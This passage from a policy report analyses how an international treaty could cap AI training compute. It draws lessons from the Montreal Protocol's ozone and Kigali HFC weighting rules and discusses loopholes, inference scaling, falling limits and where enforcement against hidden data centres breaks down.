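The two later runs also total 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, well over the limit for a single post-training run. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to approve stages 2, 3 and 4, so they would know about all three. But they would have to decide for themselves whether stages 3 and 4 were one run, and American and Chinese inspectors might disagree. A written rule for adding stages together would let the developer work out the answer before starting.

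The last row may overstate the danger, because the old model already exists and the new one is smaller and may be less capable. Under that rule, even a tiny model trained on a few pages of the old model's writing would exceed the ceiling. Drafters who want to count teachers therefore need to set a minimum amount of borrowed data below which the teacher does not count. That minimum would give developers another threshold to stay under.

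### The EU's one-third rule

Many companies modify models that someone else trained, and few would bother with small changes if they had to take responsibility for the whole model. To address this, the European Commission (2025) set a threshold in its guidelines on the AI Act. A company that modifies another's model becomes responsible as a provider if its modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Even then, it has to document only the changes and the new training data, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

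If the company doesn't know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains. The threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model that poses systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models.

The rule applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that anything the original developer does to its own model, before or after release, is part of that model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The developer therefore cannot divide its work into a series of supposedly new models, and it remains responsible for the model throughout.

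Because the allowance is a fraction, it grows with the original model:

| Compute of the original model | Largest modification below the line |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |

In the last case, an outsider could use ten times the compute at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk and still not become a provider. MIRI's limit for post-training is a fixed 10²³ FLOP, however large the original model was. A fixed limit is safer for very large models, but it treats a minor adjustment to a large model the same as a complete rebuild of a small one.

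One-third is also high compared with the roughly 1% of pre-training compute that developers used to spend on post-training. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), lawyers report seeing institutions quickly change a model's capabilities with small data sets and far less than one-third of the original compute. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

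Several outsiders could also modify a model in turn. If three companies each add 30 per cent of the original compute, the final model has had 1.9 times the original's training compute, but none of the three has exceeded the threshold alone. A treaty could close this gap by keeping one running total for the model and making each company add to it. But each company would need the previous one's records, which may not exist for a model that anyone can download.

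The Commission mainly wanted to spare small developers, and a wide exclusion does that. The same exclusion would be too permissive in a treaty that capped capability. Drafters could combine a low numerical threshold with tests of the modified model, to identify changes that fall below the threshold but have a large effect.

### Number formats and small clusters

Two other ways to reduce a count depend on how the treaty defines its units. Under the MIRI draft, a developer can't lower the count by using shorter numbers, because operations on them count in full. But the draft leaves out operations that a chip skips, such as multiplications by zero in a model that contains many zeros. Such a model may still be as capable as one that needed the full calculation. Counting the skipped operations would close this gap but would penalise developers for saving energy.

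The draft exempts small clusters, which gives owners a reason to keep groups of chips just below 16 H100-equivalents and the matching memory limit. In response, Article V forbids governments from breaking up larger clusters to escape monitoring, and owners from rotating small groups of chips among sites to defeat it. Governments must also make reasonable efforts to watch for sales that could create new clusters.

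These rules still allow clusters that were always small. A country with a thousand separate sites of 15 H100-equivalents each would have 15,000 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Slow connections between the sites would currently make it hard to use them for one large training run. The exemption would become much more dangerous if researchers found efficient ways to train over such connections, so the draft also restricts research into decentralised training. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips could already matter if a government were determined to combine them secretly, so monitoring may have to cover fairly small data centres.

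### Exempt purposes and protected sites

Exemptions for useful work are harder to police, because they depend on what the developer intends. The parties to the ozone treaty handled this by approving amounts as well as purposes, so a company could not use an exemption to make as much as it liked. After the CFC phase-out, for instance, a country that still needed CFCs for asthma inhalers asked the other parties for a specific tonnage for a specific year.

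The MIRI draft lets its technical body exempt some runs, such as those for medical technology, but sets no limit on their size or yearly total. It also permits application-specific research that doesn't advance general capabilities. A developer that trained a broadly capable model partly on medical records could describe the model as medical.

To limit this, drafters could cap the FLOP of each exempt run and require a separate total for exempt compute. Evaluators could test whether the finished model was useful outside its stated field. That test would catch a general model labelled as medical, but narrow models can also be dangerous. MegaSyn, a narrow model, generated toxic molecules.

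The draft allows foreign inspectors less access to military and intelligence data centres and relies more on automated checks there. Governments might refuse to join without this provision, but it also gives them a reason to classify ordinary data centres as military. The treaty could require each country to list its sensitive sites in advance and cap the number of H100-equivalents they may hold.

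## How the ozone regime changed its weights and its unit

Accurate reports and narrow exclusions don't help if the unit gives a harmful activity a weight of zero. The ozone treaty had this problem with HFCs, which replaced many CFCs. HFCs contain no chlorine or bromine, so their ODP is essentially zero, but many warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same mass of CO2. Governments had to add a second unit to the treaty before they could limit HFCs.

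### A harm that counted as zero

Any quantity of an HFC equals zero in the original unit, the ODP-tonne. Adding HFCs to the list of controlled substances without changing the unit would not have limited their production, because every country's HFC baseline would have been zero and any amount of production would have met a limit of zero.

Suppose a country imports the following refrigerants in one year. R-410A, a common coolant for air conditioners, is half HFC-32 and half HFC-125 by mass, so its GWP is the average of their two GWPs under the method for blends in UNEP OzonAction's fact sheet.

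| Refrigerant | Tonnes | ODP | ODP-tonnes | GWP | Tonnes of CO2-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 10,900 | 109,000 |
| HCFC-22 | 100 | 0.055 | 5.5 | 1,810 | 181,000 |
| HFC-134a | 200 | 0 | 0 | 1,430 | 286,000 |
| R-410A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2,087.5 | 208,750 |
| Total | 410 | | 15.5 | | 784,750 |

The HFCs make up none of the country's total in ODP-tonnes but 63 per cent of it in CO2-equivalent. If the country replaces its HCFC-22 with the same mass of R-410A, its total falls by 35 per cent in ODP-tonnes but rises by 4 per cent in CO2-equivalent, so the increase in warming does not show up in the old unit.

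### What the Kigali Amendment changed

Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing HFCs under the treaty in 2009, and governments adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* contains the full text. These are the main changes to the count:

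| Part of the treaty | Change |
|---|---|
| Annex F (new) | Lists 17 HFCs in one group and HFC-23 alone in another, each with a GWP |
| Article 2J (new) | Limits HFC production and consumption in CO2-equivalents, and requires factories to destroy by-product HFC-23 |
| Article 3, paragraph 2 (new) | Requires parties to use the listed GWPs for the HFC limits |
| Annexes A and C | Add GWPs for CFCs and many HCFCs beside their ODPs |
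| Article 2, paragraph 9 | Lets the parties adjust GWPs as they already could ODPs |

The new unit is used alongside the old one. In the example, the CFC-12 still counts as 10 ODP-tonnes under the CFC limit and the HCFC-22 as 5.5 under the HCFC limit. Only the HFCs, at 494,750 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, count toward the new limit. The GWPs of CFCs and HCFCs are used mainly to calculate the HFC baseline, which includes a credit for past use of HCFCs.

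Several rarely used HCFCs have no listed GWP, and under a footnote, parties must use zero for these until they agree on a value. A zero lowers the baseline and so makes the HFC limit slightly stricter, even though it looks lax beside the rule for ODPs, which takes the highest value in a range.

Article 2J requires developed countries to cut their HFCs to 15 per cent of the baseline by 2036. Most developing countries froze theirs in 2024 and must reach 20 per cent in 2045. Countries with the latest baselines, such as India, have until 2028 to freeze theirs and until 2047 to reach 15 per cent.

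The weights matter more for HFCs than they did for the original CFCs, whose weights ranged only from 0.6 to 1.0. In the main group of HFCs, they range from 53 to 9,810. A company that replaces HFC-134a with the same mass of HFC-152a, which has a GWP of 124, lowers its count by 91 per cent. It can lower the count to zero with hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), newer refrigerants that the amendment leaves out because they cause little warming. Companies can therefore keep selling as much refrigerant as before while the controlled quantity falls, as intended.

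HFC-23 is mostly a by-product, so it needed a different rule. Since 2020, parties that make HCFCs or HFCs have had to ensure that each factory destroys its HFC-23 "to the extent practicable", using approved technology. Governments must report each factory's emissions, including leaks, vents and whatever escapes from the destruction equipment, but not gas that the factory captures. Unlike CFCs, HFC-23 escapes from a limited number of known plants, so governments can count its emissions.

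The rule sets no numerical limit, and its results depend on honest measurement inside the plants. Reported HFC-23 emissions still differ from estimates based on air samples, a concern at the parties' meeting in November 2026, according to KT Press's *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

### Adjustments and amendments

The parties can revise the treaty by two routes. An adjustment changes the weights or the schedule of cuts for substances that the treaty already controls. An amendment can add substances, a new unit or new kinds of obligation. The procedure for adjustments is in Article 2, paragraph 9 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987):

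| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | ODPs, GWPs, and the size and timing of cuts | The list of substances, the unit and the rest of the text |
| Parties it binds | All of them, including any that voted against it | Only those that ratify it |
| When it takes effect | Normally six months after parties receive formal notice | For Kigali, 1 January 2019, after at least 20 ratifications, or 90 days after a later party ratifies |

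The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, provided that it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries that vote. The 1987 text instead required the two-thirds to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave large users more power to block a change.

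The Kigali changes required an amendment because the Montreal Protocol's annexes did not list HFCs and its Article 3 had no rule for CO2-equivalents. By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. That was three more than in July, when UNEP's Ozone Secretariat counted 25 parties still to ratify.

Ten years after the amendment was adopted, the 22 countries that have not ratified it include five for which the negotiators made exceptions. Iran, Iraq and Qatar received the later schedule, and Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan received a more generous baseline than other developed countries. All five have a growing reason to ratify, because from 2033 parties to the amendment must ban trade in HFCs with countries outside it.

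An amendment is slow, but it can make later revisions faster. The parties can now change the GWPs or the HFC schedule through the quicker adjustment procedure, and those changes will bind every country that has ratified the Kigali Amendment.

### Changing the weight of methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil and stored crops. At their meeting in Vienna in December 1995, the parties lowered its ODP from 0.7 to 0.6. The change to the annex is one line in *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, and no country had to ratify it.

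The new weight did not change how much methyl bromide anyone could use. As with carbon tetrachloride, the weight cancels out, because the gas is alone in its basket. The baseline for developed countries is their calculated level in 1991. Suppose a country used 10,000 tonnes in 1991 and must cut its use by half:

| | ODP of 0.7 | ODP of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7,000 ODP-tonnes | 6,000 ODP-tonnes |
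| Limit of 50% | 3,500 ODP-tonnes | 3,000 ODP-tonnes |
| Methyl bromide permitted | 5,000 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes |

Changing a weight works only if officials also recalculate the baseline. If they had kept the old baseline of 7,000 ODP-tonnes and applied the new weight to current use, the 50 per cent limit would have permitted 5,833 tonnes, 17 per cent more than with a recalculated baseline.

Adjustments to the schedule had much larger effects. In 1995 the parties also agreed on a series of cuts for developed countries, and in 1997 they brought those cuts forward. For the same country, the permitted tonnes are:

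| From | Schedule of 1995 | Schedule of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 10,000 | 7,500 |
| 2001 | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| 2003 | 7,500 | 3,000 |
| 2005 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 2010 | 0 | 0 |

Both schedules allow exceptions for important uses. They also exclude methyl bromide used for quarantine or to treat goods before shipment, so a country can report zero while still fumigating cargo.

### Why legal weights stay fixed

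The original five CFCs have the same ODPs in the treaty's amended annex of 2016 as they did in 1987, though scientists have revised their estimates. The World Meteorological Organization's 2010 assessment put CFC-114 at 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the treaty, halon-1211 at 7.9, compared with 3, and halon-1301 at 15.9, compared with 10.

Errors like these can allow substitutions that increase ozone damage. Under the legal weights, a country could stop making one tonne of halon-1301 and make 3.33 tonnes of halon-1211 instead. By the 2010 estimates, this would increase the damage from 15.9 to 26.3 ODP-tonnes, or by about two-thirds. The error mattered less once limits reached zero, since there was little left to exchange. HFC limits will not reach zero, so errors in the HFC weights will continue to matter.

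Updating the weights would also have costs. The treaty gives HFC-134a a GWP of 1,430 and HFC-32 a GWP of 675, while the IPCC's 2021 assessment gave 1,526 and 771. Suppose a country's baseline consists of 1,000 tonnes of HFC-134a, its limit is 15 per cent, and it now uses only HFC-32:

| | Treaty GWPs | GWPs of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (tonnes of CO2-equivalent) | 1,430,000 | 1,526,000 |
| Limit of 15% | 214,500 | 228,900 |
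| HFC-32 permitted | 318 tonnes | 297 tonnes |

If the parties adopted the newer values, a country that used 318 tonnes would exceed its limit without changing anything, while a country with a different mix of gases might gain. Every update would therefore give governments a reason to argue about the science for the sake of their quotas, as they already do over methane in climate policy. The change for methyl bromide avoided this because it left every party's permitted tonnes the same.

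UNEP OzonAction describes the treaty's GWPs as standard "reporting values". Because the values are fixed, officials can compare a country's reports from different years, and companies can work out years ahead how much of each gas a limit will allow. Durwood Zaelke, president of the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development, argues in Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* that binding schedules gave manufacturers a reason to invest in substitutes, because they knew roughly when the market for old chemicals would shrink. Weights that changed with every assessment would have made that timing harder to predict.

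This stability is worth having as long as the errors in the weights are small compared with the differences between the gases. The newer GWP for HFC-32 is 14 per cent higher than the one in the treaty, but HFC-32 still has only about half the weight of HFC-134a, so the treaty still encourages companies to switch from HFC-134a to HFC-32.

### Nitrous oxide and the falling count

The treaty has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press, but that figure can refer only to substances the treaty controls. It does not control nitrous oxide, which SciTechDaily's *Climate Change Is Altering a Key Greenhouse Gas* reports is now the leading ozone-depleting substance that people emit. The concentration of nitrous oxide reached about 337 parts per billion in 2024 and is rising by nearly 3 per cent a decade.

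The gas comes from farming and industry as well as natural soils and the ocean. Sunlight breaks most of it down in the stratosphere, but some of it forms nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone in a repeating cycle, as Oxford (2026), in *Climate change speeds up destruction of key greenhouse gas*, explains. Each tonne does little damage. In 2009 A. R. Ravishankara and colleagues estimated its ODP at about 0.017. But human activities release roughly 10 million tonnes a year:

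10,000,000 × 0.017 = 170,000 ODP-tonnes

Weighted by ozone-depletion potential, human-caused nitrous oxide emissions are about 13 times the rise in CFC-11 emissions that caused alarm in 2018. Nitrous oxide now leads other ozone-depleting substances in current emissions, but chlorine from old CFCs, which will stay in the air for decades, still does more damage.

Most human emissions of nitrous oxide come from soil to which farmers have added fertiliser or manure, so there is no production figure to limit. Governments would have to measure emissions from millions of fields or limit fertiliser, which people need to grow food. A smaller share comes from factories that make nitric acid and adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon. The parties could regulate those factories one by one, as they do for HFC-23. At the November 2026 meeting, 14 civil society organisations asked governments to act on nitrous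 oxide and other uncontrolled threats, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*.

The omission has not prevented recovery. According to WMO, the 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) says that WMO and UNEP have published the executive summary of the next assessment and that the full report is due at the end of 2026. In a November 2025 preview, the assessment's scientists said that chlorine and bromine from the main controlled gases were still declining. They also found that HFC emissions, which would still count as zero under the original unit, caused more warming in 2024 than emissions of all ozone-depleting substances together,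 according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 6 November 2025* (2025).

### What made the change possible

By 2016 the parties had almost three decades of experience with reporting, scientific panels and binding cuts. They also had the Multilateral Fund, which has helped developing countries pay for compliance since 1991. Mostafa Tolba, the former UN environment chief who helped create the treaty, called it a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to *Climate action whose time is here* in The New Indian Express. Governments began with modest cuts and accepted larger ones as they gained confidence.

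The change was expensive even though the institutions to carry it out already existed. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it carried over from earlier years. The Environmental Investigation Agency had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion.

The first AI treaty would have no such institutions and no national reports from which to calculate a new baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* summarises research, but governments have not agreed to revise any limit based on its findings. Drafters could write an adjustment procedure into the treaty from the start, but the voting rule would be hard to agree on. Under the ozone treaty's present rule, other countries could outvote the United States and China on limits that mainly affect American and Chinese companies.

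The Kigali negotiators also had a second unit ready, the GWP. Climate negotiators had used it since the 1990s, so the parties could copy a table of values, despite the disputes about methane. The candidate units for AI, effective compute and capability indices, are much less settled.

The comparison between ozone and AI is weakest on substitutes. A refrigerator needs a gas that carries heat, and chemists could find one that did this without destroying ozone, and later one that caused little warming. In AI, the same ability often makes a general model both useful and dangerous. A method that gives the same capability with less compute is a substitute for the buyer, but it carries the same risk. Narrow systems for tasks such as medical imaging may be closer to a true substitute, though they cannot replace a general model in most of its uses.

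An AI treaty would share one advantage of the ozone regime, the small number of producers. But limits on ozone-depleting chemicals also created a market for substitutes, from which several of the chemical companies could profit. Chip makers have no comparable replacement to sell if a treaty limits total computing capacity.

After Kigali changed the unit, officials still recorded tonnes of gas that left factories and crossed borders, and only the multiplier was new. If the parties to an AI treaty moved from FLOP to a capability score, however, inspectors would have to test finished models instead of checking chip records, and developers would have to give them access that the original treaty might not require.

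## Revising a compute limit as AI methods change

A tonne of CFC-11 destroys about as much ozone now as it did in 1987, so the ozone treaty's limits on it have not weakened with age. A limit on training compute would weaken unless it was amended. If a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, developers can still train a more capable model under that limit each year, because better algorithms and data give more capability for the same compute. They can also let a finished model compute for longer on each request, which makes it more capable without adding to the training count.

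### Capability gained after training

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero shows how much inference compute can improve a system's performance. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, the best human Go players are in the low 3,000s. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the program's final rating as 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, but only 3,055 when it used its network's output without searching. Its training compute was the same in both cases.

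Language models gain in a similar way when they reason in steps before answering or try several solutions. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, has tried to measure how much of their recent improvement comes from this. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model that he assumed was its starting point. He estimated what Sonnet 3.7 would score with no more tokens than the earlier model used. He credited any improvement at that length to training and the rest to longer reasoning:

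| Test | Gain from training (percentage points) | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the earlier model's answers. The analysis covers one company's models and assumes that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of tokens, a trend that cannot continue up to 100 per cent. Ord says longer reasoning still accounts for most of the gain if the lines are curved.

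He also expects developers to rely more on inference. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards successful answers. Ord estimated from OpenAI's results, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that increasing inference 100-fold typically improves performance as much as increasing reinforcement learning 10,000-fold. Developers could make such large increases in training only while they were starting from a very small amount.

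More recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than testers usually allow:

| Test | Usual maximum (tokens) | New maximum (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
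| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Software gains are small partly because testers already allow large token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software results by about 25 per cent, but HealthBench scores hardly moved even with over 600 times as many tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

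These results may overstate what users would get, because McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers and counted a task as solved if any was right. In half the trials, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models.

The effect is larger on hacking tasks. AISI measures a model's 80 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. It also made the trend over the past year about 60 per cent steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

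Some of the growth in inference compute reflects larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that researchers should compare the model's cost with the cost of paying a person for the same work. If a new model handles longer tasks at the same small fraction of human cost, the improvement comes from a better model, even though each task uses more tokens. In AISI's data, the tokens needed for a task rise roughly in line with the time a person would take, which fits this distinction. This weakens Ord's claim that future progress will make AI labour increasingly expensive. A limit on training compute still leaves a gap, because the same model can do more when its operator pays for more tokens.

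### What inference does to the limit

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* offers a rule of thumb for converting extra inference into training compute. Each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training:

equivalent training compute = C × I^0.7

C is the actual training compute and I is the factor by which inference compute increases. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The studies behind the rule give exponents from 0.5 to 1, so the equivalent training compute could be from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Many methods also stop helping after inference compute has grown by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, although OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much as the company's smallest reasoning model.

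Existing laws mostly leave inference out of their thresholds. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the triggers in the European Union's AI Act and the revoked US executive order count only training compute. Ord points out, however, that once the European trigger applies, the accompanying code of practice requires developers to consider inference when they assess a model's risks.

One advantage of heavy inference for a treaty is that a cap on chips would restrict widespread use of models that rely on it, even though a cap on training would not. If each task takes 100 times as much compute, a given stock of chips can work on only one-hundredth as many tasks at once. But the cap on chips would do little to prevent misuse that needs only a few successful answers, such as help with a biological weapon. Inference is also easier than training to spread across many small data centres, which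 makes it harder to monitor.

### How fast the limit must fall

If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a limit has to shrink by the same factor to hold capability constant:

limit after t years = starting limit ÷ gᵗ

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore falls to 10²² FLOP after ln 100 ÷ ln g years. The table uses three of the published efficiency estimates. Its last column applies each rate to MIRI's threshold for monitoring clusters, 16 H100-equivalents, and shows when that threshold would fall to the capacity of a single consumer computer, which is between a tenth and a third of an H100's.

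| Efficiency gain per year | Limit after one year (FLOP) | Years until the limit reaches 10²² | Years until one consumer computer needs monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²³ | 4.2 | 3.5 to 4.6 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.6 | 2.2 to 2.8 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²² | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.2 |

Once the ban had fallen to 10²² FLOP, MIRI's reporting threshold, three H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed could exceed it in 100 days. To keep the reporting threshold a hundredfold below the ban, the parties would have to lower it to 10²⁰ FLOP, which a hobbyist with a single chip could cross by accident.

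These figures leave out most of the growth in inference. If the inference that models can usefully apply to dangerous tasks also grew tenfold a year, Ord's rule would add a factor of about 5. With a threefold gain in training efficiency, the limit would have to fall 15-fold a year and would reach 10²² in 1.7 years. The higher efficiency estimates already include some gains from post-training, so multiplying them by 5 would count part of the improvement twice.

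### Where enforcement fails first

In their 2026 study, Koopmanschap and Barten asked which parts of enforcement would still work as limits fell. They divide enforcement into monitoring declared sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden facilities. They call the level at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point".

Monitoring declared sites does not depend much on the limit, because inspectors already know where the chips are. If they cannot tell what the chips are doing, they can have the operator cut power to the whole building. Tracking new chips also remains workable, because so few companies make them, and governments could halt production as a last resort. A secret factory for advanced AI chips is infeasible today. It would become more feasible if a violation needed fewer or simpler chips, but the factory would still be easier to find than the small data centres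 that could then break the limit. Monitoring sites and tracking chips would both become more expensive as more companies and countries became able to break the limit.

Finding hidden facilities becomes much harder as they shrink, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's physical signs with the training that each site could do in 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed in FP16:

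| Chips at the site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Training in 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 3.4 × 10²³ |

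The largest of these sites fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where a group of cooling towers would look out of place. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every known site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

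Other evidence also weakens as sites get smaller. A site that draws 10 megawatts day and night stands out in a utility's records, though factories and cryptocurrency miners do too. A site that draws 0.1 megawatts looks like millions of ordinary businesses, and an owner with a private generator can avoid the utility. Aircraft can capture more detail than satellites but need permission to fly overhead. Sensors that detect vibration from cooling equipment can help confirm a suspicion, but inspectors must already know where to put them.

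Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners aren't deliberately hiding them. They cannot rule out that facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would stay undiscovered if the owners were hiding them.

By this standard, MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is too low for satellites to be reliable even at the start, since a site with about 300 H100s could reach it in 100 days. MIRI's plan therefore has to rely on chip records, informants and intelligence agencies from the beginning. A 10-megawatt site could do at most 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A limit that started at 10²⁷ FLOP would fall to that level after 3.1 years if it were divided by 3 each year, 1.9 years if divided by 6 and 0.8 years if divided by 60.

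A falling limit complicates the search for older chips, even if officials track every new one. A hidden group of 500 chips might be under the limit in the first year but over it by the third, so inspectors would have to start looking for groups they had ignored.

The study assesses only technical feasibility and assumes that governments carry out the measures properly. It does not examine legal obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's work, or what would happen after they found a violation. It also leaves out consumer graphics cards, which would matter more as limits fell. The 10-megawatt figure is based on one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

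### Lowering the number

Treaty drafters could schedule reductions in the compute limit in advance or leave each one to later decisions. Scher and colleagues expect the parties to their proposed agreement to change its thresholds after it takes effect. Under one emergency procedure, a technical body could lower a limit immediately for 30 days, after which the political council would have to approve the change.

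An emergency power is most useful against a sudden discovery. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. To offset another gain of that size, the technical body would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. It would first need to learn of the discovery, which the inventors would have reason to keep secret. A developer halfway through a legal run would object to a sudden ban, and the parties would need a rule for unfinished models. Countries outside the council could object that they had no vote. Either the United States or China could let an emergency reduction lapse by refusing consent.

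Companies can plan around a schedule more easily, as they could with the ozone treaty's cuts, and it does not require a new vote each year. But the drafters have to guess the rate of progress. If they assume threefold a year and progress is sixfold, the effective compute the limit permits doubles each year, and after four years the limit is 16 times too high. If they assume sixfold and progress is threefold, it is 16 times too low after four years, and developers of harmless models will rightly complain. Regular reviews could correct the rate, but governments would then argue about efficiency estimates, which already differ widely.

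### Restricting research into better methods

In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues propose banning some research into AI algorithms so that a compute limit loses effectiveness more slowly. If the ban reduced efficiency gains from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² after 11.4 years, instead of 4.2, to offset those gains. They also want to prevent sudden advances like the transformer, and new approaches to AI that need so little compute that a FLOP limit would hardly affect them.

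To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, and an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

Researchers have good reason to object, since the ban would make it illegal to study some scientific questions. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They would permit work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars, but such work is hard to separate from general AI research, because a method that helps a small medical model learn from less data might also help a general one. A few people with a modest number of chips can test an idea, so this ban would be harder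 to verify than a ban on large runs. Interviews would also be less useful for verification if AI systems did more of the research. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much such bans would slow progress.

### Limiting how models run

A cap on operating speed, such as Aguirre's 10²⁰ FLOP/s, restricts inference directly, but only for systems that fill a huge data centre. The gains that AISI measured need far less compute. A trillion-parameter model uses at most about 10²⁰ FLOP to process 50 million tokens, AISI's larger budget, so a system running at Aguirre's limit could process them all in one second.

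A cap low enough to prevent this would have to apply to each task, so inspectors would need to know which requests belonged together. A user could evade the cap by dividing one task among several accounts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes the underlying difficulty as a change from regulating dangerous objects to regulating dangerous uses.

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference. Fifteen build on technology that large companies already sell or use, but Ansari rated none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, and states are the parties a treaty most needs to bind. Ansari also warns that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does, so the public as well as cloud companies would oppose it. Scher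 and colleagues focus on training partly because controls on inference would be more invasive.

### Testing models as well as counting compute

Regulators could also restrict any model that passes a capability test, even if it is below the compute limit. This would catch a small model that had become dangerous through better algorithms or reasoning. Ord recommends that testers assume a large inference budget. As a simpler option without a test, he suggests a lower compute threshold for models whose post-training lets them make good use of extra inference.

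The treaty would have to specify the token budget for each task, because it can determine the result. Suppose a treaty restricts any model with a time horizon above 8 hours on hacking tasks. AISI estimates that a leading model has a horizon of about 2 hours when testers allow 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours when they allow 50 million, so it would be restricted only at the larger budget. Five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' study would take up to 17.8 billion tokens at the larger budget, compared with 0.9 billion at the smaller one. AISI is trying to predict high-budget results from tests with smaller budgets.

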